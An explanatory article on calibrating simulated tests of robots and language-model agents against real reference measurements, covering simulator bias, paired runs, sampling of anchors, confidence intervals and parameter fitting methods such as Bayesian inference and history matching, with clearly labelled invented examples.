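# Calibrating simulated evaluation environments against real reference measurements

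## What it means to calibrate a simulated test

Engineers who want to know how a robot or a software agent will behave in use often test it first in a simulator, which is a program or a role-playing language model that stands in for the real environment. They can run thousands of simulated tests, but no simulator matches the real environment exactly, and some of the mismatch shifts every result in the same direction. Calibration uses a few real reference measurements to reduce this one-sided error. Engineers and statisticians developed much of the method for computer models of physical processes, such as air flow and structural vibration, and researchers now apply it to robots and language models. The word has a separate meaning in forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

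### What counts as a simulator

The most familiar kind of simulator is the physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of two common robot-arm set-ups. They then ran the same policies (trained programs that turn camera images into movements) in simulation and on the real arms.

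*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, simulates the customer. A language model receives written instructions describing a customer's request and chats with the agent under test, whose success depends on the final state of the shop's or airline's database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues put human participants in the customer's place and found that the simulated customers were too cooperative, which inflated the agents' success rates.

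A simulator can also consist mostly of recordings. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The users' words are real, and the simulation consists of treating the new model as the one they were talking to.

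### Why people test in simulation

Real robot trials take time and staff because someone has to reset the scene and record what happened after each one, and few can run side by side. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that most research studies therefore use few trials, for example 20 to 40. Repeatability is a second reason to use simulation. Li and colleagues point out that lighting, camera positions and workspaces differ between laboratories and are hard to standardise. A simulator can hold all of them fixed while the tester varies one condition with almost no extra effort.

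Simulated tests are also safer. A simulated robot can drive into a shelf without damaging anything, and a model can be deceptive in a replayed conversation without misleading a real user. Before a product is released, there is no real use to measure, so a developer who wants a number at that stage has to get it from some kind of simulation.

How well skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots depends on the task. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how the company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation and reported that the skill carried over to the real machine with no adjustment. Researchers who tried the same approach with hammering a nail had much less success. Unlike the floor under a walking robot, a hammer shifts in response to the robot's movements, and a small error in the simulated forces can make the simulation reward a technique that fails on a real nail.

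### The error that repetition cannot remove

A simulated score can be wrong in two ways. One is scatter: run the test again with a different random start and the score changes a little. Statisticians measure this scatter by its *variance*, and averaging over more runs shrinks it. The other is *systematic error*, or *bias*. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines it as the mean of an infinite number of repeated measurements minus the true value. The definition already disposes of the hope that more runs will help, since it starts from infinitely many. For an average over *n* independent runs, each with variance σ², the two parts add up as follows:

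expected squared error = bias² + σ²/*n*

Only the second term contains *n*.

Suppose a robot completes 74% of its deliveries in reality but would complete 80% in the simulator over an endless series of runs. If a tester observes 80% success in 100 simulated runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 88%, which still includes the real rate. After a million runs, the interval narrows to 79.9% to 80.1%, so the tester is more confident in an estimate that is still about six percentage points too high.

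The simulator is still useful. Its typical error after a million runs is 6 percentage points, while 25 real trials of the same robot would have a typical error of about 9 points from random variation alone. Real testing becomes more accurate than the simulator only at about 53 trials, which is more than many published robot studies include. But measuring the simulator's 6-point error requires real trials to compare against.

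Published results show the same distinction between scatter and bias. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept one customer-service agent fixed and changed only the language model that played the customer. Over three runs with each model, the standard deviations ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, yet the agent's average success rate was 67.0% with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. More runs would make each average more precise but wouldn't show which of them, if either, matches the success rate with real customers.

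Simulators are biased partly because their builders cannot measure everything they would have to copy. *AutoEval* (2025), a project on testing robot policies in the real world, gives friction coefficients and motor delays as examples of quantities that are hard to measure precisely. In its experiments, the remaining gaps between simulation and reality also affected some policies more than others, so simulated and real tests ranked the policies differently. Bias therefore depends on both the simulator and the system under test. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the robotics notion to agents built on language models and defines the gap as a function of the policy π, G(π) = ψ<sub>s</sub>(π) − ψ<sub>r</sub>(π), where ψ<sub>s</sub> and ψ<sub>r</sub> are the same metric computed in simulation and in reality.

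Adding detail to the model does not always help either. argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post written for a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, cites a self-driving study in which a crude model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. In other cases, a subtle error in the model can ruin the result. Engineers usually cannot tell beforehand which parts of the model need to be accurate.

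### What the real measurements are for

Before anyone can speak of bias there has to be a true value for the simulator to miss. The *target quantity* is the real-world number that the test should estimate. Badithela and colleagues write it as

μ* = E[Y(X)], with X drawn from D<sub>env</sub>

Here X is one real environment (an object, its starting position, the lighting), Y(X) is the policy's outcome there on a scale from 0 to 1, and D<sub>env</sub> is the population of environments that the tester cares about. Changing the population changes the target quantity, even for the same robot. To define a target quantity, the tester has to replace "Does the robot work?" with a more specific question, such as "In what share of next month's deliveries does the robot arrive without a collision?"

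An *anchor* is a real reference measurement used to correct the simulator. It may be a physical reading, such as the friction of a floor, or the outcome of a real test. Anchors have errors of their own, so a single one is rarely strong evidence. A *paired run* is one test case run both in reality and in the simulator under matched conditions. Badithela and colleagues recreate each real scene in simulation with the same object, pose and background, then run the same policy in both. Pairing matters because cases differ in difficulty. If the real trials used heavier objects than the simulated ones, the difference between the two averages would reflect both the simulator's bias and the effect of weight.

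Measurement scientists have long recognised that calibration cannot remove all bias. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, allows a correction for a *known* systematic error, but the US standards institute, NIST, notes that systematic error and its causes cannot be completely known. Calibrating a simulated test against anchors identifies part of its unknown bias and corrects that part.

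### An invented example: the corridor

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company tests a delivery robot in a simulated warehouse corridor 100 m long. Floor grip, the coefficient of friction between wheel and floor, determines how quickly the robot can brake. An engineer records the simulator's grip at five positions and measures the real floor's grip at the same positions.

| Distance along corridor | Simulator | Real floor | Real minus simulated |
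|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 30 m | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| 50 m | 0.58 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| 70 m | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| 90 m | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.04 |

Every difference is negative, so the simulator overestimates the floor's grip at every point. Because braking distance is inversely proportional to grip, the real robot would need about 15% more room to stop than the simulated one at 10 m, and about 7% more at 90 m. The error shrinks by 0.01 at each step down the corridor, even though the grip values themselves go up and down. Real data would hardly ever be this regular. Running the simulator again at 10 m would return 0.60 again.

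The company wants to know how many deliveries will succeed. That number depends on several things, including grip, so the engineer can choose where to intervene.

### Three places to make the correction

The first place to calibrate is in the simulator's parameters. This method uses the anchors to choose new values for a list of adjustable settings, and every later run uses those values. Li and colleagues calibrated their simulated arms this way by replaying recorded commands and adjusting stiffness and damping until the simulated hand followed the recorded path closely. In the corridor, the engineer could lower the simulator's friction setting by 0.06 everywhere. The average error would then be zero, but differences from −0.02 at the near end to +0.02 at the far end would remain, because one setting for the whole floor cannot reproduce a trend.

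A correction can instead adjust the simulator's output, condition by condition. Comparing the simulator's outputs with real measurements at the same conditions yields a rule for how much to add to the output at any condition, ideally with a margin of uncertainty. The simplest rule is a constant factor. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) gives the example of a model whose predictions are always 10 percent too low, which its user can raise by 10 percent. For the corridor, the rule would subtract 0.08 from the simulated grip near the entrance and 0.04 near the far end, and the braking calculation would use the corrected grip.

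Statisticians often combine these two corrections in a model that Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan introduced in 2001. As *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) sets it out, a real measurement is the sum of three parts, which one can write as

z(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where f is the simulator, x the conditions, θ the best values of its parameters, and ε the error of the measurement. The remaining term, δ(x), is the *discrepancy*: the difference between reality and the simulator that persists even at the best settings, as a function of the conditions. The last column of the corridor table is thus not yet the discrepancy, since nobody has tuned the simulator. What remains after the tuning is.

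The third place to calibrate is the final score. The tester computes the *rectifier*, which is the average of real minus simulated outcome over some paired runs, and adds it to the average score of a much larger number of simulated runs. The result is one corrected estimate of the target quantity. If the simulator has shown 80% success and the paired runs came out 6 points worse in reality, the corrected estimate is 74%, and the tester can calculate it without knowing that the floor caused the difference.

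Correcting the score does not require knowing why the simulator is wrong, which makes the method attractive but also limits it. The corrected 74% applies only to one robot and one population of deliveries, and a new braking program would require new pairs. A better friction setting might work for every robot that uses the corridor, if friction was the problem. If it was not, the engineer has offset one error with another, and the two may no longer cancel when conditions change. The engineer can make both corrections, but should change the friction setting first, because a rectifier calculated before that change applies only to the old simulator.

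Fields use the word "calibration" differently. Engineers who model fluid flow mean the first kind of correction. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve agreement with experimental data. The JCGM defines it as a two-step procedure that first relates an instrument's readings to known standards and then uses that relation to turn new readings into results. This is closer to correcting the output. The wide sense, any use of anchors to reduce systematic error, covers both of these, as well as corrections to the score.

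### Calibration and validation

A close fit to the anchors is no evidence that the simulator is accurate elsewhere. Engineers therefore distinguish calibration from *validation*, the comparison of a model with real data to see whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. CEA's *Calibration in the context of VVUQ principle*, a documentation page from the French atomic energy commission, describes calibration as taking the model as given and finding the parameter values that bring it closest to the observations. It describes validation as assessing how much confidence the model deserves, given the remaining differences. The National Research Council judges this against a tolerance that depends on the model's purpose, so the same corridor simulator might be accurate enough for slow robots but not for fast ones.

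Validation data must play no part in the fit. William Oberkampf, a consultant interviewed in NAFEMS's *Model Calibration and Model Validation* (2023), tells engineers who want to reuse their calibration data, "You're fooling yourself." A model with enough free settings can match one reading for the wrong reasons, as his interviewer, Gregory Westwater, illustrates with an example from early in his career. Westwater had to predict whether a sensitive device at the cool end of a hot structure would overheat. At least three heat-transfer quantities were uncertain, and by adjusting them he could get exactly the right temperature at the device. He avoided this mistake because he had a row of temperature sensors along the whole structure, so he looked for values that fitted everywhere.

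Calibration can reduce accuracy elsewhere: the NPARC Alliance cautions that tuning a code improves agreement for one class of problems but may make the code less general. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) explains that validation within the Kennedy–O'Hagan model means determining whether the simulator needs a discrepancy term or represents reality adequately by itself. In the corridor, the question is whether the leftover differences of up to 0.02 are larger than the error of the grip measurements. If the instrument is only accurate to within 0.03, five readings are weak evidence of a trend.

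The same discipline applies where there are no physical parameters to tune. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave before they inspected the held-out records of its real use, and then compared the two. Keeping the data used for fitting separate from the data used for checking is harder with only a few reference measurements. An engineer who fits a correction to all five corridor measurements has none left to check it, and must either measure the floor at a sixth position or fit the correction to fewer than five.

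## Choosing the real measurements

A tester who can run only a few dozen real trials has to choose which cases to test. The choice matters as much as the number of trials, because a correction learned from unusual cases may be wrong for ordinary ones.

### From a question to a list of cases

The engineer starts by defining the target quantity, which for the delivery company is the share of next month's deliveries that arrive without a collision. The engineer lists the cases in that population, say 1,000 planned deliveries with their loads, routes and times of day, and writes down what counts as a success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends defining detailed success criteria ahead of time. Otherwise, someone who has just watched a robot almost finish a task may be tempted to count it as a success. The engineer then chooses the cases for real trials, runs each of them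 in the simulator under matched conditions, and records how far off each real measurement could be.

Sometimes nobody can list the whole population. Badithela and colleagues wanted to test how well robot-arm policies handle varied objects, but they found no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, as a stand-in for the population. Their statistical guarantee covers only that collection, and applying the result to a real kitchen requires judgement.

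### Spread-out or random anchors

The engineer needs a curve to correct the simulated grip along the whole corridor, so the anchors should be spread over its full length. Five positions drawn at random would leave the last 30 m without a reading about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). *Inhibitory geostatistical designs for spatial prediction taking account of uncertain covariance structure* (2016) describes the same problem for maps. Completely random locations are independent of the mapped quantity, as standard inference requires, but they cover the area unevenly, which makes the map less accurate.

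The best positions depend on the shape the engineer expects the curve to have. If the error follows a straight line, readings at the two ends determine its slope most precisely. Brus, in *Introduction to sampling for mapping*, compares a random sample with one optimised for a straight-line model. The optimised sample contained only the cases with the lowest and highest values of the predictor, and cut the standard error of the slope from 0.118 to 0.050. But an engineer who measured only the ends of the corridor would miss an oily patch in the middle. Krishna, Joseph and Ba (2020), in *Robust Experimental Designs for Model Calibration*, therefore plan physical experiments that remain useful if the computer model has the wrong form. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) instead starts with a set of simulator runs and real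 observations, then chooses further measurements in sequence.

To correct an average score with a guarantee, a tester needs to pick the cases to measure for real with a random number generator. The tester can then work out how much the result would vary from one draw to another without assuming anything about where the simulator goes wrong. Brus, in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, calls this advantage validity, meaning that the stated uncertainty is objective and, with a large enough sample, confidence intervals contain the true value about as often as they should. A statistical model of how the error varies can give a more precise answer from the same number of measurements, provided the model is reasonably good. Brus prefers random sampling when validity matters more than precision.

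An engineer who wants both a curve and an average can divide the corridor into five 20 m sections and pick one position at random in each. Every point on the floor then has the same chance of selection, and every section gets measured. Spreading out the anchors usually makes the average more precise too. In Brus's simulations of a field with spatial structure, averages from a regular grid with a random starting point varied considerably less than averages from fully random points.

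### How easy cases bias the correction

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the corridor simulator is nearly right about light loads and far too optimistic about heavy ones.

| Load | Share of deliveries | Real success | Simulated success | Real minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80% | 80% | 82% | −2 points |
| Heavy | 20% | 50% | 72% | −22 points |
| All | 100% | 74% | 80% | −6 points |

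An engineer who runs the real trials only with light loads, perhaps because they are easier to carry back to the start, will find a difference of about −2 points and report a corrected success rate of 78%. The true rate is 74%, and more trials with light loads would not remove the error.

Testers can introduce this bias even when no rule excludes hard cases. In *RoboChallenge*, which describes a service that tests submitted policies on real robots, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared testers who prepared the same tasks in different ways. Testers who had built the models moved the objects between trials in a way that looked random but favoured positions where the robot had already succeeded, and they recorded higher success rates. Complete newcomers got less stable results, partly because they did not know how widely to vary the object positions.

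Fitting a statistical model to the anchors does not remove the bias. Brus simulated a field with a mean of about 10 and sampled it mostly where the values were high. He then filled in the map with kriging, a standard interpolation method that statisticians describe as unbiased, and the predictions were still 0.48 too high on average. Kriging is unbiased over all the fields that its model could have generated, but a one-sided sample can still distort the map of a particular field.

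Easy cases can also make the anchors uninformative. Badithela and colleagues tested one policy from four starting positions, one of them hard, and found a correlation of about 0.59 between real and simulated outcomes. Without the hard position, the correlation was about −0.05. The policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

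### Measuring the hard cases more often

The company might still want to test heavy loads more often than they occur, because it knows least about them. This won't bias the estimate if the company knows each case's probability of selection and corrects for it. Suppose the engineer runs real trials for 50 of the 800 light deliveries and 50 of the 200 heavy ones. The plain average of the differences would be about −12 points, because heavy loads make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the population. To correct for this, the engineer weights each difference by dividing it by its probability of selection. Each light delivery had a 1 in 16 chance of selection, so it counts 16 times, and each heavy one had a 1 in 4 chance, so it counts 4 times. The weighted average returns to −6 points.

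This is stratified sampling, with light and heavy loads as the strata. A sample proportional to the population needs no weights, but it includes very few anchors from rare strata. When Brus divided 500 sampling points in proportion among four types of vegetation in the eastern Amazon, moist forest received 459 and mangrove received 2, which is too few to support a separate correction for mangrove.

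Active sampling extends the idea to individual cases. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let a predictive model decide which cases deserve a real measurement. Let f(X<sub>i</sub>) be the prediction for case *i*, which here is the simulated outcome, and Y<sub>i</sub> the real outcome. The tester measures case *i* with probability π<sub>i</sub>, and ξ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the measurement takes place and 0 if it does not. The estimate over *n* cases is

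θ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ [ f(X<sub>i</sub>) + (Y<sub>i</sub> − f(X<sub>i</sub>)) ξ<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub> ]

Since ξ<sub>i</sub> equals 1 with probability π<sub>i</sub>, the ratio ξ<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub> averages to 1, and the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. If every case has the same probability, the formula reduces to the ordinary simulated average plus the rectifier. The variance is

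Var(θ̂) = (1/*n*) ( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1) ] )

so a large error in a case with a small π is expensive. As *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) summarises the result for averages, the best π is proportional to the root-mean-square error expected for that kind of case. The tester can estimate these errors from earlier paired runs.

In the invented example, suppose real and simulated outcomes disagree in 4% of light deliveries and 30% of heavy ones. The rule would then assign about 59 of 100 real trials to light loads and 41 to heavy ones. By the variance formula, the standard error falls modestly, from 3.2 points with uniform sampling to 2.9. A bad guess about where the simulator fails can increase the error by much more. With 96 light trials and only 4 heavy ones, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise to 5.8 points because each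 heavy delivery counts fifty times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports the same failure in its experiments, where extreme probabilities can make active sampling very noisy when the uncertainty scores are poor. It proposes a more cautious sampling rule.

Zrnic and Candès demonstrated their method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research. Badithela and colleagues draw their cases uniformly and list active selection of real environments as future work. Uniform or stratified sampling is safer for a first round of anchors, when nobody yet knows where the simulator goes wrong.

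Weighting works only if every case had some chance of selection and the tester knows that chance. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sim2Val* that real test data often over-represent "interesting" or safety-critical situations. If engineers saved those recordings because something caught their attention, no one knows the selection probabilities.

### How many real trials

For a success rate, the usual way to express the uncertainty of a small sample is a binomial confidence interval. The exact version, named after Clopper and Pearson, asks which true success rates are compatible with the result. Take 9 successes in 10 trials. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which 9 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

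10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.555

At the upper limit, 9 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 and *p* = 0.997. The robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55.5% to 99.7%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% exact interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% | 44.2 points |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 80.5% to 95.9% | 15.4 points |
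| 927 of 1,030 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.8% | 3.8 points |

NVIDIA gives the intervals for 70 and 1,030 trials in a blog post about its robot benchmark RoboLab. The width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many trials. Going from 10 to 70 trials should narrow the interval by a factor of about 2.6, and the actual factor is 2.9.

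Other formulas give somewhat different limits. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which runs ten trials per task, uses the Wilson interval and gets 60% to 98% for nine successes. The Wilson interval is narrower than the exact interval, but it contains the true rate only about 95% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) explains that the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size and true rate, provided that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution.

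Trials run on a single afternoon may not be independent, since they share the same light and the same operator. According to Brus, *n* observations with an average correlation of ρ estimate the mean of a statistical model as precisely as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 20 trials from one session have an average correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 7 independent trials for estimating performance over all sessions. Spreading the real trials over different days can therefore be more useful than adding trials to the same day.

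A typical robot study runs 20 to 40 trials, which puts it between the first two rows of the table. *RoboDojo* (2026) runs 180 real trials per policy, but only 10 on each of its 18 tasks. Its best policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials on some tasks, a result compatible with any true success rate from 2.5% to 55.6%.

The tester should also fix the number of trials in advance, because the exact interval is no longer reliable if they stop as soon as the score looks good. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes a sequential test for comparing two policies, which lets the tester check interim results and stop early without losing the guarantee. These counts apply to real success rates. The number of pairs needed for a rectifier depends on how much the differences within pairs vary, which in turn depends on the quality of the matching.

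### Making a pair comparable

Even a perfect simulator will often disagree with reality on a single pair of runs. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time from a given starting position, both in reality and in simulation, one real run and one simulated run will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). This disagreement is due to chance, but it makes the rectifier noisier. Averaging many simulated runs from the same position removes the simulator's half of this variance without more real trials.

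Badithela and colleagues ran the simulator from 20 positions inside a 2 cm square around the real starting position and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seed in both settings, so that policies that generate movements from random noise would start with the same noise on the real and simulated robots. The movements can still diverge, because the simulated camera images differ slightly from the real ones.

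The real scene also has to match the simulated one. Yakefu and colleagues lay a reference photograph over the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two images line up. In their experience, this gave more stable results than having experienced testers place the objects from memory. Someone calibrating a simulator can do the same with a rendered image of the simulated scene as the reference. Developers might tune their models to fixed reference scenes, though Yakefu and colleagues had not seen this happen.

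In driving tests, engineers can use log replay to get pairs of real and simulated drives from past recordings. A car records sensor data on the road, and engineers then rebuild the scene in a simulator and run the same driving policy through it. Luo and colleagues obtained 138 pairs at intersections and 75 on curvy roads this way, and compared measures such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Their simulator can render new camera views when the simulated car leaves the recorded path.

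The real and simulated runs in a pair must use the same driving policy. If a human driver or an older policy made the real recording, the difference between the runs also includes the effect of changing the driver. Other road users also cause mismatches. In the simplest replays they follow their recorded tracks, so if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind it won't slow down in response.

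### Errors in the reference

Real measurements vary as well. Badithela and colleagues note that repeated trials from the same starting position can end differently. Yakefu and colleagues measured success rates that ranged from 0% to 100% between test sessions with the same model, task and props. *AutoEval* evaluated one policy nine times with 50 trials each, and the first seven results stayed within about ±10%. Chance alone could explain this variation, since a success rate measured over 50 trials varies by about ±14 points when the true rate is 50%.

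Random errors of this kind average out over many anchors. The engineer can estimate their size by repeating the grip measurement a few times at one position. After that, measuring a new randomly drawn case usually improves an average more than repeating an old one, because it also averages over the differences between cases.

Errors that drift or that all anchors share are harder to handle. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of robot policies on a set of low-cost arms, reports that a carton and a strip of velcro wore out during the evaluation, which may have changed the difficulty of their tasks. The front camera at one station was misaligned for every policy but one. *AutoEval* pauses for 20 minutes every six hours to let the robot's motors cool.

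Many laboratories guard against drift by running competing policies in random order without telling the operator which one is active. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) did this from each starting position, so that changes in light, wear and attention affected all policies about equally. This makes the comparison between policies fair, but calibration requires each policy's actual success rate. If a misaligned camera lowers every policy's success rate by five percentage points, the ranking may stay the same, but every reference measurement will be five points too low.

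People who grade the outcomes also make errors. Two graders may disagree about whether a parcel that landed crookedly on the shelf counts as delivered, and the company can measure this by having both score the same recordings independently. But graders who agree may still be wrong, since both may be too lenient. Suppose the graders count one failed delivery in ten as a success and make no other mistakes. A robot with a true success rate of 74% will score 76.6%, and the corrected simulator will reproduce that error even if the company collects more pairs.

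If every real measurement is too high by the same amount *b*, the average of real minus simulated is also too high by *b*, and so is the corrected result. For example, a grip meter that reads 0.03 too high everywhere on the corridor floor would still give consistent-looking readings. Where it showed 0.52, the true grip would be 0.49, and the robot would need about 6% more room to stop than the corrected simulator predicts.

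More anchors from the same instrument cannot reveal such an error. The engineer has to check the meter against a surface of known friction, or measure some positions with a second method that is unlikely to share the error. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, apply the second idea to disaster statistics, where counties' reported losses depend partly on how well each county collects data. They estimate the reporting error using other measurements related to the true damage, such as sensor readings. Their method assumes that whatever distorts the reports does not affect these other measurements. They note that a subset of cases with known true outcomes would help correct such errors but is often infeasible to obtain.

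## Fitting the simulator's parameters to the measurements

An engineer can use the reference measurements to correct the simulator itself. The engineer chooses which parameters to adjust and how to measure the distance between simulated and real behaviour, then searches for settings that make this distance small. A careful engineer also reports the whole range of settings that fit about equally well. Many people skip this step because the search has already returned a setting they can use.

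### From a distance to a best setting

A parameter is worth adjusting if its real value is uncertain and if changing it would change something that the anchors recorded. The usual distance is a sum of squared errors, and the best setting is the one that minimises it:

θ̂ = argmin<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> (z<sub>i</sub> − f(x<sub>i</sub>, θ))² / σ<sub>i</sub>²

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the real measurement under conditions x<sub>i</sub>, f(x<sub>i</sub>, θ) is the simulator's output under the same conditions, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Dividing by σ<sub>i</sub>² gives precise measurements more weight. If all the measurements are equally precise, the best single shift for the corridor's grip is the average difference, −0.06.

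Engineers call this *system identification* when the simulator describes something that moves, such as a robot arm. It suits a fast simulator with a few parameters and plenty of data. With several parameters, the distance can have more than one low point, and a search that accepts only improvements stops at the nearest one. *Simulated annealing* reduces this risk. It tries random changes to the settings and keeps every improvement, but early in the search it also accepts some changes that increase the distance, so it can leave a poor low point.

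### Different settings can fit equally well

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delivery robot stops 30 cm after the stop command when it drives at 1 m/s. The simulator calculates the stopping distance *d* from the speed *v*, the delay *t* before the brakes act, the friction μ and the gravitational acceleration *g*:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*)

| Delay | Friction | Stop from 1 m/s | Stop from 2 m/s |
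|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.255 | 30 cm | 100 cm |
| 0.20 s | 0.510 | 30 cm | 80 cm |
| 0.24 s | 0.850 | 30 cm | 72 cm |

All three settings fit the measurement perfectly, and a least-squares search could return any of them. If the middle row is correct, an engineer who uses the bottom row will expect the faster robot to stop 8 cm sooner than it does. Repeating the test at 1 m/s would not reveal the mistake.

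Adding a single stop from 2 m/s would determine the friction if the measurements were exact. But if each distance has a standard error of 2 cm, the two stops together still leave a one-standard-error range for friction of about 0.42 to 0.66. Measuring friction directly works better here. The grip meter read 0.52 near the entrance, which matches only the middle row.

### Reporting a distribution

Bayesian methods keep all the settings and give each one a probability. By Bayes' rule,

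p(θ | z) ∝ p(z | θ) p(θ)

The *prior* p(θ) describes what the engineer believed about θ before the measurements, and the *likelihood* p(z | θ) is how probable the measurements would be if θ were right. Their product, rescaled to a total of 1, is the *posterior*. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−½ × the sum of squares above). With a flat prior, the least-squares setting is the peak of the posterior, and the posterior's width shows how uncertain that setting is.

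For the corridor, a grip meter with a standard error of 0.01 gives a 95% interval of −0.069 to −0.051 for the shift. This assumes that the same shift applies to the whole floor. A hundred readings would narrow the interval to about −0.062 to −0.058, which still excludes the −0.08 needed at 10 m. The fitted shift compensates for an error in the simulator's form, which only a discrepancy term can represent.

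For most robot simulators, nobody can write the likelihood as a formula. *Simulation-based inference* avoids this problem by using only runs of the simulator. Its oldest version, approximate Bayesian computation, draws settings from the prior, runs the simulator with each, and keeps the settings whose output is within a small distance of the real observation. A smaller distance gives a better approximation of the posterior but discards more runs.

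*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) avoids the rejection step. It draws settings, runs the simulator with each, and reduces every run to a few summary statistics. It then trains a model to predict a distribution over settings from these statistics. Given the statistics of a real run, the model returns an approximate posterior, which may have several peaks.

One test uses a cart that has to balance a pole of unknown length and mass. After 1,000 training simulations and ten observed runs, the posterior had separate peaks, because a long, light pole explained the runs about as well as a short, heavy one. Judging from the published scores, the posterior density was hardly higher than under the uniform prior at the true length, but about five times higher at the true mass. A single best setting would have hidden this difference. But the "real" runs in these experiments came from the same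 simulator with known settings, so the results do not show what happens when the simulator itself is wrong.

This approach suits cases where the simulator is fast enough for thousands of training runs and the tester wants the final result to reflect uncertainty about the settings.

### Ruling settings out

*History matching* starts from the opposite end and removes the settings that are very unlikely to fit. The name comes from the oil industry, where engineers matched reservoir models to past production. Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues (2022), in *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package*, define the *implausibility* of a setting θ for one measurement z as

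I(θ)² = (E[f(θ)] − z)² / (V<sub>emulator</sub> + V<sub>measurement</sub> + V<sub>discrepancy</sub>)

The numerator is the squared gap between the expected simulator output and the measurement. The denominator is the sum of three variances. The first is the variance of the *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation of a slow simulator, built from a limited number of runs. This variance is largest far from those runs. The other two variances cover measurement error and the simulator's imperfection.

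A common cut-off is I = 3, because at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. With several measurements, the strictest rule discards a setting if its implausibility exceeds the cut-off for any one of them. The engineer then runs the simulator at some of the remaining settings, builds a better emulator for that smaller region, and repeats the process in rounds called waves.

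For the robot that stops in 30 cm, the standard deviation is 1 cm for the measurement and 2 cm for the discrepancy. A setting for which the simulator returns 38 cm has an implausibility of 8/√(1 + 4) = 3.6, so the engineer discards it. If the 38 cm is only an emulator's estimate with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the implausibility falls to 8/√(1 + 4 + 16) = 1.7, and the engineer keeps the setting until the next wave. A setting can thus survive because it fits well or because the emulator's estimate is still too uncertain to rule it out.

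History matching may also rule out every setting, and *Model dispersion with PRISM* (2019) points out that it can show that no best setting exists. In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) warn that approximate Bayesian computation and similar methods return some posterior even when nothing fits. An empty result is useful because it shows that the simulator is wrong or that the stated error margins are too tight. But the engineer has to choose the discrepancy variance, and if it is large enough, almost no setting will be ruled out.

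History matching suits slow simulators with many parameters. It can also come before a Bayesian fit. *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) suggests that it can help make a later full calibration more efficient. In robotics, Mehta, Handa and colleagues (2021) found in *A User's Guide to Calibrating Robotic Simulators* that researchers were analysing fitting methods without consistent tests and metrics, and proposed a common set of benchmarks.

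### Parameters the data cannot determine

Some parameters remain uncertain after any of these procedures. *Domain randomisation* draws a new value for such a parameter in each simulated run. Roboticists developed it for training, because a policy trained on many different simulated floors is more likely to work on the real one.

How wide the range should be depends on the task. Ramos and colleagues trained a simulated arm to move a puck under varying friction. When the arm could push repeatedly and correct its course, a wide uniform range of friction worked very well. When it had to slide the puck to a target with a single push, the same range led to very poor performance, because each level of friction requires a different push. Drawing friction from the narrower posterior gave better results near the true friction value.

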